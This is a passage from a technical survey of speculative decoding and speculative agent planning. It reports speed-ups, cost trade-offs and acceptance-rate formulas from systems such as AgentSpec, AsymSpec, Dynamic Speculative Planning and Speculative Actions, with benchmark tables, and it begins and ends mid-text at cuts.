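| D-PACE | Qwen3-8B | 1 | 5.08 |
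| PaPaSpec | Qwen3-8B | 2 | 5.98 |

PaPaSpec runs 18% faster than D-PACE but uses twice as many chips. Its speed-up also varied widely between tasks, and was 7.57 on competition mathematics and 3.08 on chat. Its average speed-up fell to 4.70 when the model sampled at temperature 1.

Speculative speculative decoding speeds up small target models less than it does Llama-3.1-70B. When Hersche and colleagues rebuilt it for Qwen3-8B with a 0.6-billion-parameter draft model, it ran only 2.29 times as fast as ordinary decoding. In the vLLM tests, a run of this draft model took more than a third as long as a run of the target, which probably explains much of the difference.

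### Unfamiliar text

A drafter, a small network trained on top of a finished target model, learns to imitate the target only on the text in its training set. *Osprey* (2026) reports that an EAGLE-3 drafter trained on mathematics had an average of 5.06 tokens accepted per round on mathematics but only 1.86 on code. The target's answers remain correct in such cases, but most of the speed-up disappears.

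*Only Accepted Tokens Count* (2026) examined the same problem with Romansh, a language spoken in Switzerland. The published training sets of add-on drafters contain no Romansh, yet all the target models could write it. How much a drafter's performance dropped depended on how its developers trained it. A head trained together with the model has seen the same text as the model, but an add-on drafter has not, so operators need to measure an add-on drafter again on the text they serve.

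### Busy servers

A busy server has little spare compute for speculation. In the vLLM tests, EAGLE's speed-up on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 1.73 with one request to 1.21 with 128. Trees did worse because the model has to check many tokens that turn out to be wrong. With 64 requests, the 21-token tree was slower than ordinary decoding on every task.

Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpec*, explain this with a simple estimate. Let D be the number of drafted tokens in a step and ρ the share that the target rejects. Each accepted token saves time t_A, and checking any token costs time t_V. The time saved per step is then about

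$$D\big[(1-\rho)\,t_A - t_V\big]$$

On an idle chip, t_V is close to zero and almost any draft helps. As the chip fills up, checking a token comes to take as long as writing one, so t_V approaches t_A and the saving approaches −Dρt_A. Accepted tokens then save no time, and each rejected token adds as much time as writing one. Wang and colleagues found that an Nvidia A100 reaches this point at about 256 tokens per run, close to the figure of about 240 in the earlier example with Google's chips. With 64 requests, three drafted tokens for each are enough to fill the A100.

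Speculative decoding can still speed up generation under heavy load. Hersche and colleagues served Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a model that uses only a small part of its weights for each token. With D-PACE drafts, it ran 1.63 times as fast as with ordinary decoding for one request and 1.75 times as fast for 64. The model does little arithmetic per token, which may be why the hardware still had spare capacity.

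### Identical output that differs

Routine serving techniques can also cause the rounding differences described in the previous section. In *Vega-Fafnir*'s experiment, checking four tokens per run changed 90 of 150 outputs. Without any drafting, padding the prompt to a standard length changed 102, and running four requests together changed 104. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that over 90% of one model's greedy answers differed between configurations in 16-bit (bfloat16) arithmetic, but only 2.2% did in 32-bit arithmetic.

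*Vega-Fafnir* tried to repair the mismatches by recomputing only the tokens where the target's top two choices were nearly tied, but 58 of 100 outputs still differed, compared with 61 without the repair. The repair had little effect because runs over several tokens had already written slightly different numbers into the KV cache, and the recomputation read those numbers. Rebuilding the cache one token at a time made all 100 outputs match but required 7.2 target runs per token, far more than ordinary decoding.

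Some differences from ordinary decoding are caused by bugs. Requests that run together usually have different numbers of tokens accepted, so their texts fall out of alignment. Zhang, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Batch Speculative Decoding Done Right*, showed that several existing programs handled this incorrectly and corrupted the record of token positions. After they fixed the errors, about 95% of the output matched ordinary decoding, and they attributed the remaining differences to rounding.

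Rounding differences do not seem to make answers worse. *FACT* compared scores with and without speculation on 60 coding and 60 mathematics problems. With speculation, scores were 3 percentage points higher on coding and the same on mathematics, and both results were within the margin of error. The test had too few problems to detect a small loss.

### What relaxed rules give up

Some systems accept a drafted token if it is good enough, even when the lossless rule would reject it. In the three-token example of the previous section, the lossless rule keeps three out of four drafts of "failed". A looser rule that kept them all would raise the acceptance rate from 0.8 to 0.9, but it would also move the output towards what the smaller model would write, with "failed" appearing 40% of the time instead of 30%.

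Whether this matters depends on the task, so testing has to replace the mathematical guarantee. Test results on one kind of text may not hold for another. *Training-free Dropout Sampling for Semantic Token Acceptance in Speculative Decoding* (2026) examined Auto-Judge, a rule that learns from examples which drafted tokens are acceptable. On text unlike its training data, Auto-Judge still accepted more tokens than the lossless rule, but answer quality fell quickly. Unfamiliar text only slows a lossless system, but it can make a relaxed system's answers worse without slowing it, which is harder for the operator to notice.

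### Inside an agent

An agent's growing prompt contains file listings, search results and earlier commands as well as ordinary prose. Most drafters are trained on texts of fewer than 4,000 tokens, according to *LongSpec* (Yang, Du and colleagues), and an agent's history soon exceeds that length.

*TraceSpec* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) measured speculative decoding on real browsing and coding tasks, using Qwen3-8B with DSpark, a recent drafter that also guesses a block of tokens together. In browsing, the number of tokens gained per round rose from 3.6 when the context was under 2,000 tokens to 5.5 when it was between 16,000 and 32,000. Yet output fell from 83 to 23 tokens per second. These speeds include the time spent reading the history, which speculation does not shorten.

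Acceptance rises with context length partly because long contexts contain a different mix of steps from short ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared only tool calls from step 20 onwards, within the same tasks. As the context grew from 8,000–16,000 tokens to 16,000–32,000, the tokens gained per round fell from 6.2 to 5.3 in browsing but hardly changed in coding. Coding agents repeat file names, code fragments and whole commands, so longer histories also give a drafter more to copy. *AgSpec* (2026) argues that existing copying methods miss much of this material because they search a fixed collection or the current model call rather than the whole session and the project's files.

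Speculation, including simple copying, can slow down a busy server. Wang and colleagues ran an agent that solves programming-contest problems, using Qwen3-8B in vLLM. With one request at a time, EAGLE-3 was more than 2.5 times as fast as ordinary decoding. Once the server could run more than 32 requests together, speculation was slower than ordinary decoding. The target model rejected 53% of the tokens proposed by EAGLE-3 and 89% of those proposed by simple copying.

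They found that text in an agent's history mostly recurs within the same kind of step. Reasoning repeats earlier reasoning, and tool calls repeat earlier tool calls. Their system, AgentSpec, therefore copies only from earlier text of the same kind that belongs to the same user request. It also gives longer drafts to requests whose history is more repetitive, and keeps the total within the chip's spare capacity. This cut the rejection rate to 26%. With up to 256 requests running together, the speeds relative to ordinary decoding were:

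| Task (Qwen3-8B) | EAGLE-3 | Simple copying | AgentSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | 0.85 | 0.66 | 1.30 |
| Software bugs (SWE-bench) | 0.80 | 0.63 | 1.31 |
| Research reports | 0.98 | 0.83 | 1.07 |
| General assistant tasks (GAIA) | 0.93 | 0.61 | 1.07 |

The largest gain, a speed-up of 2.02, came from a different model, GPT-OSS-20B, on the programming contests. AgentSpec is designed for agents that label the parts of their output, but without the labels its speed-up on the same contests fell only from 1.30 to 1.27. On tasks with little repetition, such as GAIA, it saves only a few per cent.

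Many operators compress long histories, for example by giving the model a tool's name and arguments but not its documentation. The model then runs faster but makes more mistakes. In *AsymSpec*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the lost information through the draft model. The target reads the compressed text, while the small draft model reads both the full and the compressed text. The difference between the draft model's two predictions shows what the missing text would have changed. When the target rejects a token, the software adds this difference to the target's scores before choosing a replacement. It also accepts drafted tokens more readily where the two predictions differ widely.

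One example is a call to a tool that records health data. Given only the tool's name and arguments, the target model left the seconds out of a time and wrote the measurements as free text. With the draft model's help, it used the format the documentation required.

This gives up the lossless guarantee, which requires both models to condition on the same text, and Liang and colleagues state plainly that AsymSpec does not preserve the target's distribution. They tested it with Qwen3-32B as the target and a 4-billion-parameter draft model:

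| Method | Questions on long documents | Tool use | Speed | Arithmetic for reading the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone, full text | 65.5 | 66.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Target alone, compressed text | 45.0 | 57.7 | 1.17 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary speculative decoding, full text | 65.7 | 66.1 | 1.73 | 1.04 |
| AsymSpec | 59.7 | 63.5 | 1.45 | 0.23 |

AsymSpec recovers most of what compression loses. But ordinary speculative decoding on the full text was faster and more accurate, so the reason to use AsymSpec is that it does less arithmetic. The saving was smaller in live agent runs, where the test harness compressed the history less. On GAIA, AsymSpec needed 78% of the arithmetic of the full-text target. It solved 24.2% of the 165 tasks, seven more than the full-text reference, which solved 20.0%.

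Better drafts also speed up an agent's whole task by less than they speed up its text generation. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, DSpark produced 10–14% more tokens per round than DFlash, but whole tasks finished 2.7–7.1% sooner. With a 4-billion-parameter target, the average browsing task took 82.9 seconds with DSpark and 89.2 with DFlash. The time not spent generating text went to reading the history, waiting for tools and other overheads.

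## Interactive and Dynamic Speculative Planning: drafting an agent's next steps

Faster token generation shortens each step, but the agent still takes its steps one after another. *Interactive Speculative Planning* (Hua, Wan and colleagues, 2024) addresses this wait by drafting whole steps. A faster agent guesses the next several actions, while the agent whose decisions the user wants works on all of those steps at the same time.

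The two agents need not run different models. In most of the experiments both ran GPT-4-turbo, a large OpenAI model, and the draft agent was faster only because it wrote less reasoning before each action. The terms "draft agent" and "target agent" are therefore more accurate.

### One batch, step by step

1. Both agents start writing the next step from the same history.
2. The draft agent finishes first. The system carries out its action, adds the action and its result to a provisional history, and starts both agents on the following step from there.
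3. This continues until the draft agent is k steps ahead, a limit that the operator sets. By then, up to k calls to the target agent may be running at once, each with a history one step longer than the one before.
4. When a target call finishes, the system compares its action with the drafted one. If they match, the drafted step stands, and the target call for the next step has been working from the right history.
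5. At the first mismatch, the system replaces the drafted action with the target's and carries that out. It cancels all later calls by both agents, because their histories contain the wrong step, and drafting restarts from the corrected history.

In one example, a user wants to split a restaurant bill with three friends. Both agents begin with "split money". The draft agent then requests money from friend A, but the target agent first verifies A's account on the payment app Venmo. The system drops the request and everything the draft agent planned after it.

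To study the timing, Hua and colleagues simulated a draft agent that takes 2 seconds per step and a target agent that takes 8, with actions that take no time. If k is 4 and the third draft is wrong, a batch runs like this:

| Step | Draft agent writes (seconds) | Target agent writes (seconds) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–2 | 0–8 | match |
| 2 | 2–4 | 2–10 | match |
| 3 | 4–6 | 4–12 | mismatch, target's action replaces the draft |
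| 4 | 6–8 | 6–12 | cancelled |

The batch produces three steps in 12 seconds, while the target agent alone would need 24. If all four drafts had matched, it would have produced four steps in 14 seconds instead of 32. In general, let t be the draft agent's time per step and T the target agent's. A batch of k correct drafts then takes

$$(k-1)\,t + T \quad\text{instead of}\quad kT$$

*Scaling Speculative Decoding with Lookahead Reasoning* (2025) applies the same method to the steps of a single chain of reasoning, so three steps take 2t + T instead of 3T.

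Longer batches bring the speed-up closer to T/t, which is 4 here, but never beyond it, because the system cannot move faster than the draft agent. If every draft is wrong, each step takes 8 seconds, the same as without drafts, so in theory the method never makes an agent slower.

### Why the check changes

The token rule needs to know how probable a draft is under each model, which one run of the target supplies for a token. An agent's action, however, comes at the end of a stretch of reasoning, and many different lines of reasoning can lead to the same action. In a context c, the probability of action a is

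$$p(a \mid c) = \sum_r p(r \mid c)\; p(a \mid c, r)$$

where r runs over every reasoning text that the model could write. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁴⁵⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. The software could estimate the sum by sampling, but for each sample the target would have to write out its reasoning, which is the very work that speculation tries to hide.

Hua and colleagues require an exact match instead. The target agent writes its own reasoning and action, and the system keeps the drafted action only if it is identical to the target's. As with tokens, this preserves the target's distribution because the committed action is always the one the target chose. The draft affects only how much of the next step is done by the time the target chooses.

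The guarantee covers only a target agent that does not reread its earlier reasoning. The target's call for the next step starts before its reasoning for the current step exists, so the history can contain only actions and their results. The guarantee does not cover the original ReAct loop, which keeps each thought in the context.

Exact match accepts fewer drafts than the token rule, for actions as for tokens. If the draft agent proposes action a with probability q(a), and the target independently chooses it with probability p(a), they agree with the probability that Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Candidate Speculative Decoding*, give for tokens:

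$$\sum_a p(a)\,q(a)$$

Suppose there are three possible actions, with the same probabilities as in the token example: p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and q = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The acceptance rates are:

| How the draft agent chooses | Exact match | Token rule |
|---|---|---|
| At random, with probabilities q | 0.38 | 0.8 |
| At random, with probabilities p (a perfect copy of the target) | 0.46 | 1 |
| Always the target's most probable action | 0.6 | 0.6 |

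If the target chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a perfect copy that samples its drafts matches it only 46% of the time, because 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. Exact matching would accept four such drafts in a row only about 4% of the time, while the token rule would always accept them. No draft agent can match the target more than 60% of the time, since its chance of a match is a weighted average of the target's probabilities and cannot exceed the largest of them. A draft agent should therefore always propose the action it considers most probable instead of sampling one.

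The same limit appears in real agents. In *LEAP*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the actions of Qwen3-32B on the customer-service benchmark tau2-bench at temperature 0.6. When they reran the model from the same contexts at temperature 0, it matched only 65% of its recorded actions. On two planning benchmarks, where both runs used temperature 0, it matched about 97%. They also note that exact match guarantees each action but not a whole trajectory, because rounding differences between calls that run together can change a decision.

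Exact match rejects some drafts that would have worked. Two differently worded search queries may mean the same thing, and an agent can often complete a task in more than one way. *DualSpec* (2026), a paper on research agents, therefore calls exact match overly restrictive.

The check also takes far more computation than it does for tokens, because the target has to write every step itself instead of reading the drafts in one run. If a step takes 300 tokens, checking four steps means writing 1,200 tokens in four parallel calls. The target does at least as much work as it would alone, so all the time saved comes from running the calls in parallel. *Vanguard* (2026) describes some later systems in which the target reads each drafted step and rewrites only the ones it rejects, but this gives up the exact-match guarantee.

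### Letting the user step in

Target calls can finish out of order, and some drafts build on a step that turns out to be wrong, so showing every output as it arrives would confuse the user. The interface shows a drafted step only after the target agent has confirmed all earlier steps, and it shows the target's steps in order. The user can therefore see which step is causing the delay.

A user who doesn't want to wait for a step can interrupt and type it in. The system then cancels the target's call for that step, adds the user's input to the history and lets the other calls continue. The user can also replace a step the target has just written while the interface is presenting it, but cannot return to earlier steps. The guarantee does not cover steps the user supplies, because the target agent might have chosen something else.

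Hua and colleagues tested this only with simulated users. On ten-step tasks with a draft agent that was right half the time, the average time per step fell as the number of interruptions rose. They also used real agent runs to calculate how many times a user with a fixed amount of patience would want to interrupt. Drafting reduced this number most clearly for the least patient users.

### Time saved and money spent

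The experiments used two planning benchmarks. In OpenAGI, the agent plans a sequence of tools, such as the four needed to restore a noisy, blurry, low-resolution, greyscale photograph. In TravelPlanner, the agent plans a trip that meets a set of constraints, such as three days in Norfolk on a budget of $1,400, and has tools for searching nearly four million records.

These are the averages per task with k set to 4. In each pair, the first figure is for the target agent alone and the second is with drafts.

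| Benchmark | Draft agent | Target agent | Seconds | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAGI | action only | reasoning and action in two calls (ReAct) | 43.6 → 33.9 | 0.071 → 0.122 |
| OpenAGI | action only | reasoning and action in one call | 40.0 → 28.6 | 0.044 → 0.074 |
| OpenAGI | reasoning and action in one call | two agents debating for two rounds | 182.7 → 105.4 | 0.216 → 0.297 |
| OpenAGI | action only, GPT-3.5-turbo | action only | 5.8 → 4.6 | 0.0012 → 0.0012 |
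| TravelPlanner | action only | reasoning and action in two calls (ReAct) | 176.3 → 137.3 | 0.104 → 0.158 |
| TravelPlanner | action only | reasoning and action in one call | 121.4 → 98.1 | 0.087 → 0.139 |
| TravelPlanner | reasoning and action in one call | two agents debating for two rounds | 733.1 → 568.1 | 0.399 → 0.594 |

Most pairings saved between a fifth and a quarter of the time and cost 38–71% more. The largest saving, 42% for the debating agents on OpenAGI, is the least certain. The standard deviation of the running time without drafts was 421 seconds, more than twice the average, so a few very long runs probably inflated the baseline. On TravelPlanner, the same pairing saved 23%.

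Some tasks became slower, mostly those where the draft agent was often wrong. The theory assumes that a call takes the same time on every run and that calls do not slow each other down. Neither assumption held in practice, because reasoning length varies and the service had to handle several calls at once.

Exact match was practical on OpenAGI because there are few possible actions. On TravelPlanner, actions contain free text, so Hua and colleagues used a looser check that required the same tool names but let the arguments differ slightly, with an edit distance (a measure of how many characters differ) below 0.3. The agents delivered a plan in 55.6% of cases both with and without drafts. However, the share of common-sense constraints that the plans met fell in all three pairings: from 48.6% to 41.7%, from 41.7% to 34.7% and from 54.3% to 48.6%. These consistent drops suggest that the looser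 check let some worse steps through.

Drafted actions also run before the target agent has checked them. In the restaurant example, friend A could already have received the request for money when the target agent decided to verify the account first. The published algorithm corrects the history after a mismatch but does not undo what the drafted action did. Hua and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for low-stakes work, and suggest running drafted actions in isolated containers or asking a person to approve them.

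### Where the wasted tokens go

Guan, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Speculative Agent Planning*, examined the extra cost. They ran the same scheme on 312 OpenAGI tasks with GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, as both agents. The draft agent wrote only the action, and the target agent used ReAct. The average number of tokens per task was:

| | Draft agent, read | Draft agent, written | Target agent, read | Target agent, written | Total |
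|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent once, no waste | 6,040 | 109 | 12,716 | 1,907 | 20,771 |
| k = 2 | 10,760 | 166 | 18,163 | 2,431 | 31,519 |
| k = 4 | 19,895 | 282 | 26,610 | 2,963 | 49,750 |
| k = 6 | 34,124 | 369 | 35,080 | 3,863 | 73,436 |

At k = 6, wrong guesses added 52,665 tokens, 96% of them prompt tokens. Every call rereads the environment description, the task and the history, while the agents write comparatively little. Cancelling a call saves only the text it has not yet written, since the agent has already read the prompt. If a target call finishes before an earlier step turns out to be wrong, all its tokens are wasted.

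At GPT-4.1-mini's prices of $0.40 per million tokens read and $1.60 per million written, the target agent alone would cost about 0.8 cents per task. Speculating with k = 6 cut the time by 26% but raised the cost to about 3.4 cents, more than four times as much. Even perfect drafts would raise the cost by about a third, because the draft agent has to read the prompts too. Reusing the KV cache for text the prompts share could avoid some of the repeated reading, but Guan and colleagues charged the full rate for every prompt token.

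No fixed k, the number of steps drafted ahead, suits a whole task, because the number of steps the draft agent would get right before its first mismatch depends on where drafting starts. Averaged over the tasks, the highest count within a task was 3.53 and the lowest was 1.60. A large k is wasteful in the difficult stretches, and a small k saves less time than it could in the easy ones.

### Learning how far ahead to guess

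Dynamic Speculative Planning predicts this count and uses it as k. The predictor is DistilBERT, a small language model that reads the history so far. It runs while the draft agent writes its first step, so it adds almost no delay.

The predictor learns while the agents work. After each batch, a separate thread uses the number of drafts that matched to train a copy of the predictor, which then replaces the one in use. The thread uses temporal-difference learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which the predictor learns partly from the observed count and partly from its own predictions at later steps. Training on the observed counts alone made the predictor too cautious, and tasks took 2–11% longer than with a fixed k of 2.

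At first the predictor outputs zero, so the target agent works alone and no speculative work is wasted. With GPT-4.1-mini, the predictor became useful after three to five tasks. With DeepSeek's models, which produced training examples more slowly, it took eight to ten. The predictor's accuracy on OpenAGI was 46–64% over the first 50 tasks, depending on the agents, and 70–76% over the last 12.

Operators can trade money for speed in two ways. They can add a fixed number to every prediction, or change the training to penalize underestimates more than overestimates. A weight w between 0 and 1 sets this balance. At w = 0.9, an underestimate counts nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size. If the draft agent gets one step right half the time and three steps right the other half, the best prediction is 2 at w = 0.5 and 2.8 at w = 0.9.

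The next table shows results for GPT-4.1-mini with a ReAct target. Time saved is relative to the target agent alone. Extra cost is relative to running each agent once without waste, so it leaves out the basic cost of drafting.

| How k is set | OpenAGI, time saved | OpenAGI, extra cost | TravelPlanner, time saved | TravelPlanner, extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 18.0% | 34% | 15.4% | 62% |
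| Fixed at 4 | 25.1% | 95% | 23.5% | 206% |
| Fixed at 6 | 25.9% | 176% | 24.3% | 347% |
| Predicted, w = 0.9 | 20.9% | 34% | 19.7% | 70% |
| Predicted, w = 0.99 | 24.9% | 69% | 22.4% | 132% |
| Prediction plus 2 | 25.3% | 69% | 16.2% | 84% |

Guan and colleagues report that their method removes up to 60% of the unnecessary cost. That figure comes from OpenAGI, where they compare adding 2 to the prediction with a fixed k of 6, and both save about the same time. But k = 6 is a weak baseline, since k = 4 is almost as fast and wastes about half as much money. Compared with k = 4, the reduction is 27%. On TravelPlanner, adding 2 to the prediction saved barely more time than a fixed k of 2 and cost more. Prediction with w = 0.9 saved more time than k = 2 on both benchmarks, at the same cost on OpenAGI and a slightly higher cost on TravelPlanner.

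The advantage comes from using the task history to choose k. Guan and colleagues also tried a method that chose k only from the results of earlier guesses, without using the task itself. It cost about the same as a fixed k of 2 and was 3–10% slower.

Raising k from 4 to 6 saved less than another percentage point of time on either benchmark, because the draft agent rarely gets that many steps right in a row. Another option is to guess several alternatives for the same step. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for the resulting trade-off between cost and time.

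## Speculative Actions: guessing the next call in games, shops and searches

The planning systems guess what the target agent will do next. In *Speculative Actions*, Ye and colleagues extend this guessing to anything an agent waits for, whether a model's answer, a tool's result or a person's reply. For example, a chess-playing agent can guess its opponent's move and start working out a reply before the opponent moves.

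### Guessing an answer to start the next request

Ye and colleagues describe an agent's work as a series of requests to slow services. The agent uses its current state to build a request, made up of a service name and parameters. The answer changes the state, and the agent builds its next request from the new state. In chess, the state is the board, the request is a prompt that asks a model for a move, and the answer is the move. In an online shop, the service can be the order database or the customer, who may take half a minute to type a message.

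While the agent waits for an answer, a draft model guesses it, and the system sends the request that would follow from the guess. It records each early request in a cache, a table that it can search by service and parameters. One step works like this:

1. The system builds the request for this step from the current state.
2. If the cache already contains the same request, the system waits for the rest of its answer, updates the state and goes to the next step without guessing.
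3. If not, it sends the request and at the same time asks the draft model for k guesses of the answer.
4. For each guess, it builds the request that would come next, sends it and records it in the cache.
5. When the real answer arrives, the system updates the state and goes to the next step.

Suppose White is to move and the draft model guesses that White will advance either the queen's pawn or the king's pawn. The system starts two analyses for Black, one for each resulting board. If White then advances the king's pawn, the system keeps the second analysis, which has a head start, and stops the first. If White moves a knight instead, the system stops both and starts a new analysis for Black.

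The check requires an exact match, as in most of the planning experiments, but it compares the next requests, not the answers. A guessed search result can therefore be wrong in its details and still pass if it leads the agent to the same next search. In chess, the guess itself must be exactly right because the next prompt contains the whole board.

Ye and colleagues call the method lossless because every answer the system commits comes from the real source. As in the planning systems, this guarantee applies to each step but not to the whole trajectory.

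### Two assumptions

The method assumes that a guess leads to the correct next request with some probability p above zero. It also assumes that the system can run several requests at once, and that the wrong ones have no effects visible to outsiders, or only effects the system can undo.

Chess easily meets the second assumption because abandoning an analysis doesn't change the board, whereas deleting a record or placing an order has real effects. Ye and colleagues therefore limit early requests to those that are harmless to repeat, can be reversed by the system or run in a sandbox. For the rest, they suggest working on a copy, restoring a saved state or making up for the mistake afterwards, for example with a refund. A refund is the weakest of these remedies because the shop and the customer have already seen the order.

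These limits matter in the retail benchmark that Ye and colleagues used, where 7 of the 15 tools change records. The released code does not enforce the limits. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ported that code to tau2-bench in *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents*. The agent then solved 72.0% of airline tasks and 48.5% of retail tasks, while the target model alone solved 86.0% and 88.6%.

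### The experiments

Ye and colleagues tried the idea in four settings. Only the chess experiment measured how much sooner the agents finished.

| Setting | What the draft model guesses | What the experiment measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | The opponent's move | Accuracy and running time | 54.7% right, 19.5% of time saved |
| Retail dialogue | The customer's next message and the tool calls it will require | Accuracy only | 22–38% of calls right |
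| Search on Wikipedia | The search result, which leads to the next call | Accuracy only | Up to 46% of calls right |
| Tuning an operating system | A better setting | Response time of the tuned computer | 37.93 ms, against 54.00 ms with the slow model alone |

In the chess experiment, both players were OpenAI's GPT-5 set to high reasoning effort. The draft model was also GPT-5, but with low reasoning effort and a prompt that asked for a quick prediction. Ye and colleagues ran five games of 30 steps and counted a round as correct if any of the draft model's guesses matched the actual move.

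| Guesses per move | Rounds with a correct guess | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 41.3% | 15.0% |
| 3 | 54.7% | 19.5% |

A correct guess saved little time if the reply was obvious, because the player would have found it quickly anyway. Large savings came when the position needed long analysis. The speed of OpenAI's service also varied from call to call, and Ye and colleagues warn that the savings are not perfectly reproducible.

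**Retail dialogue.** In the retail part of tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, a language model plays a customer who wants to return an item or change an order. While the customer is typing, the draft model predicts the message, then which tool calls are needed to answer it and how many. Ye and colleagues tested several OpenAI models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Between 22% and 38% of the guessed calls were right. Stronger models guessed better, and so did pairs that pooled their guesses.

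The system has plenty of time to guess, since a customer typing 40 words per minute takes about 30 seconds to write an average message, while the faster models need 2–3 seconds according to a public leaderboard. Ye and colleagues infer that the agent can answer without waiting for a tool in roughly a third of turns, which would be true if every turn needed one call. But processing a return may involve finding the order, checking each item and starting the return. If a turn needs three calls and the system guesses each correctly 34% of the time, independently of the others, it has all three ready in only 4% of turns.

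**Search.** HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and could search for an article, look something up in it or give its final answer. While a search was running, the draft model guessed what Wikipedia would return, and the agent chose its next call based on that guess. The call counted as correct only if its tool and parameters exactly matched those the agent chose after seeing the real result. With three guesses, up to 46% were correct.

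Exact matching rejected many searches that differed only in wording, such as two ways of asking for a list of 1970s physics Nobel laureates. Stronger draft models often scored lower than weaker ones because they wrote more specific and varied queries.

Under exact match, a correct guess can save only the wait for the next search, because the target model still has to read the real page and reason again. Ye and colleagues instead describe the benefit as reasoning done in advance, while the agent would otherwise be waiting for search results.

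A later test suggests that the time saved is small. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Speculate with Memory*, gave the draft model one guess and also required an exact match. It was right 20.5% of the time on HotpotQA and 12.7% on tau2-bench. Letting it consult a record of earlier tasks, including its own past mistakes, raised these figures to 27.5% and 19.9%. They also ran the system live on 300 HotpotQA questions, and 40.0% of the guesses were correct. From the recorded times, they calculated a saving of 892 seconds out of 19,024, a speed-up of 1.05, or about three seconds on a question that takes a little over a minute.

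**Tuning an operating system.** The last experiment deliberately gives up the lossless guarantee. The Linux operating system gives each running program a short turn on the processor before switching to the next. The agent adjusts the minimum length of these turns, which is 3 milliseconds by default. Shorter turns make programs respond faster, but the processor spends more of its time switching between them.

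The target model takes 10–15 seconds to choose a setting. Meanwhile, the draft model suggests one every second, and the system applies it immediately without checking it. The target model's decision replaces the current setting when it arrives. The system needs no rollback, since each new setting fully replaces the old one. But the target model bases its decision on the draft model's trials, so it may choose differently than it would have alone.

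Ye and colleagues started one test from a deliberately bad setting of 10 milliseconds and measured the 95th-percentile response time. Over 20 seconds, this averaged 102.97 ms without tuning, 54.00 ms with the target model alone and 37.93 ms with both models. The draft model corrected the setting within about a second, while the target model needed more than ten. The test therefore mainly shows the effect of leaving that bad setting in place for ten seconds. Ye and colleagues got the 54.00 ms figure by replaying the target model's decisions from the joint run without the draft model's, rather than by running the target model separately.

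In a longer test, the joint system of both models found the best setting, 0.2 ms, in 10–15 seconds, while the target model alone took about 200 seconds. The draft model alone settled after 20 seconds on 0.55 ms, which gave a response time of 36.24 ms instead of 30.26 ms. The joint system spent 0.17 cents to find the best setting, and the target model alone spent 2.18 cents. This saving depends on stopping the search at that point, because the joint system costs more per second and would have spent 7.83 cents after 200 seconds.

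### Why one-step guessing saves at most half

Ye and colleagues also calculated how much time their algorithm can save on a long task. Let p be the chance that a guess leads to the right next request, a the average time of a real call and b the average time of a guess. The share of time saved approaches

$$\frac{p}{1+p}\cdot\frac{a}{a+b}$$

The first factor is h, the share of steps whose call started early. The system guesses only during the other steps, which make up a share 1 − h, and a fraction p of these guesses succeed. Each successful guess lets the next step's call start early, so h = p(1 − h), which gives h = p/(1 + p).

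Even if every guess is right, h is only one half. Suppose each call takes 10 seconds and guesses take no time. The first and second calls start together and finish after 10 seconds, then the third and fourth start together, and so on. Ten calls take 50 seconds instead of 100, so one-step guessing can save at most 50% of the time.

The second factor, a/(a + b), accounts for the speed of the draft model. After a correct guess, the next call starts when the guess is ready instead of when the real answer arrives. The formula assumes that call times follow an exponential distribution, in which many calls are short and a few are very long. Under this assumption, the head start averages a/(a + b) of the length of a real call. If the draft model is five times as fast as the real call, the factor is 5/6. With p = 0.5, the system then cuts the total time by 1/3 × 5/6, or about 28%.

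For the chess games with three guesses, p is 0.547, so by this formula even an instant draft model would save at most about 35%. The measured saving of 19.5% is a little over half of that. Drafting takes time, and the moves that are easiest to guess may lead to positions that need little thought, leaving less time to save.

The formula also assumes that all calls take equally long on average. This fits chess, where both players use the same model, but not an agent that alternates between long model calls and short tool calls. Guessing a tool's result can save no more than the time the tool takes. Li and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a simulated home. Their draft model needed 2.7 seconds per guess, so if the environment answered in less than three seconds, guessing took up most of the wait and left little time to save.

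### Guessing several steps ahead

A system can speculate more broadly by starting several alternatives for the next step, or more deeply by guessing further ahead along a single path until a guess proves wrong. Interactive Speculative Planning does the latter. In the version that Ye and colleagues analysed, the system sends one new real request and makes one new guess whenever an answer or a guess arrives.

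Only a limited number of calls run at once, however long the task is. If a real call takes 10 seconds and a guess takes 2, the draft model can get at most five steps ahead before the real answer confirms or rejects its first guess.

A correct guess lets the next step start after b seconds, and a wrong one delays it until the real answer arrives after a seconds. The average is pb + (1 − p)a seconds per step instead of a, so the share of time saved on a long task approaches

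$$p\left(1-\frac{b}{a}\right)$$

With p = 0.5 and a draft five times as fast, the average step takes 6 seconds instead of 10, a saving of 40%. For other values of p and the same draft speed, the formulas give:

| Chance that a guess is right | One step ahead | Several steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 17% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 36% | 60% |
| 1 | 42% | 80% |

The formula for the one-step column lets call times vary at random, while the formula for the multi-step column gives every real call and every guess a fixed duration. With fixed durations, one-step guessing at p = 0.5 would save 27% instead of 28%, so nearly all of the gap between the columns comes from guessing further ahead.

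Guessing more than one step ahead helps most when guesses are usually right. Ye and colleagues tested only one-step guesses.

### What extra guesses cost

Early calls cost money even if the system discards them. Suppose it starts k different next calls at each guess, and let p_k be the chance that at least one of them is right. The extra cost, as a multiple of the cost of working without guesses, approaches

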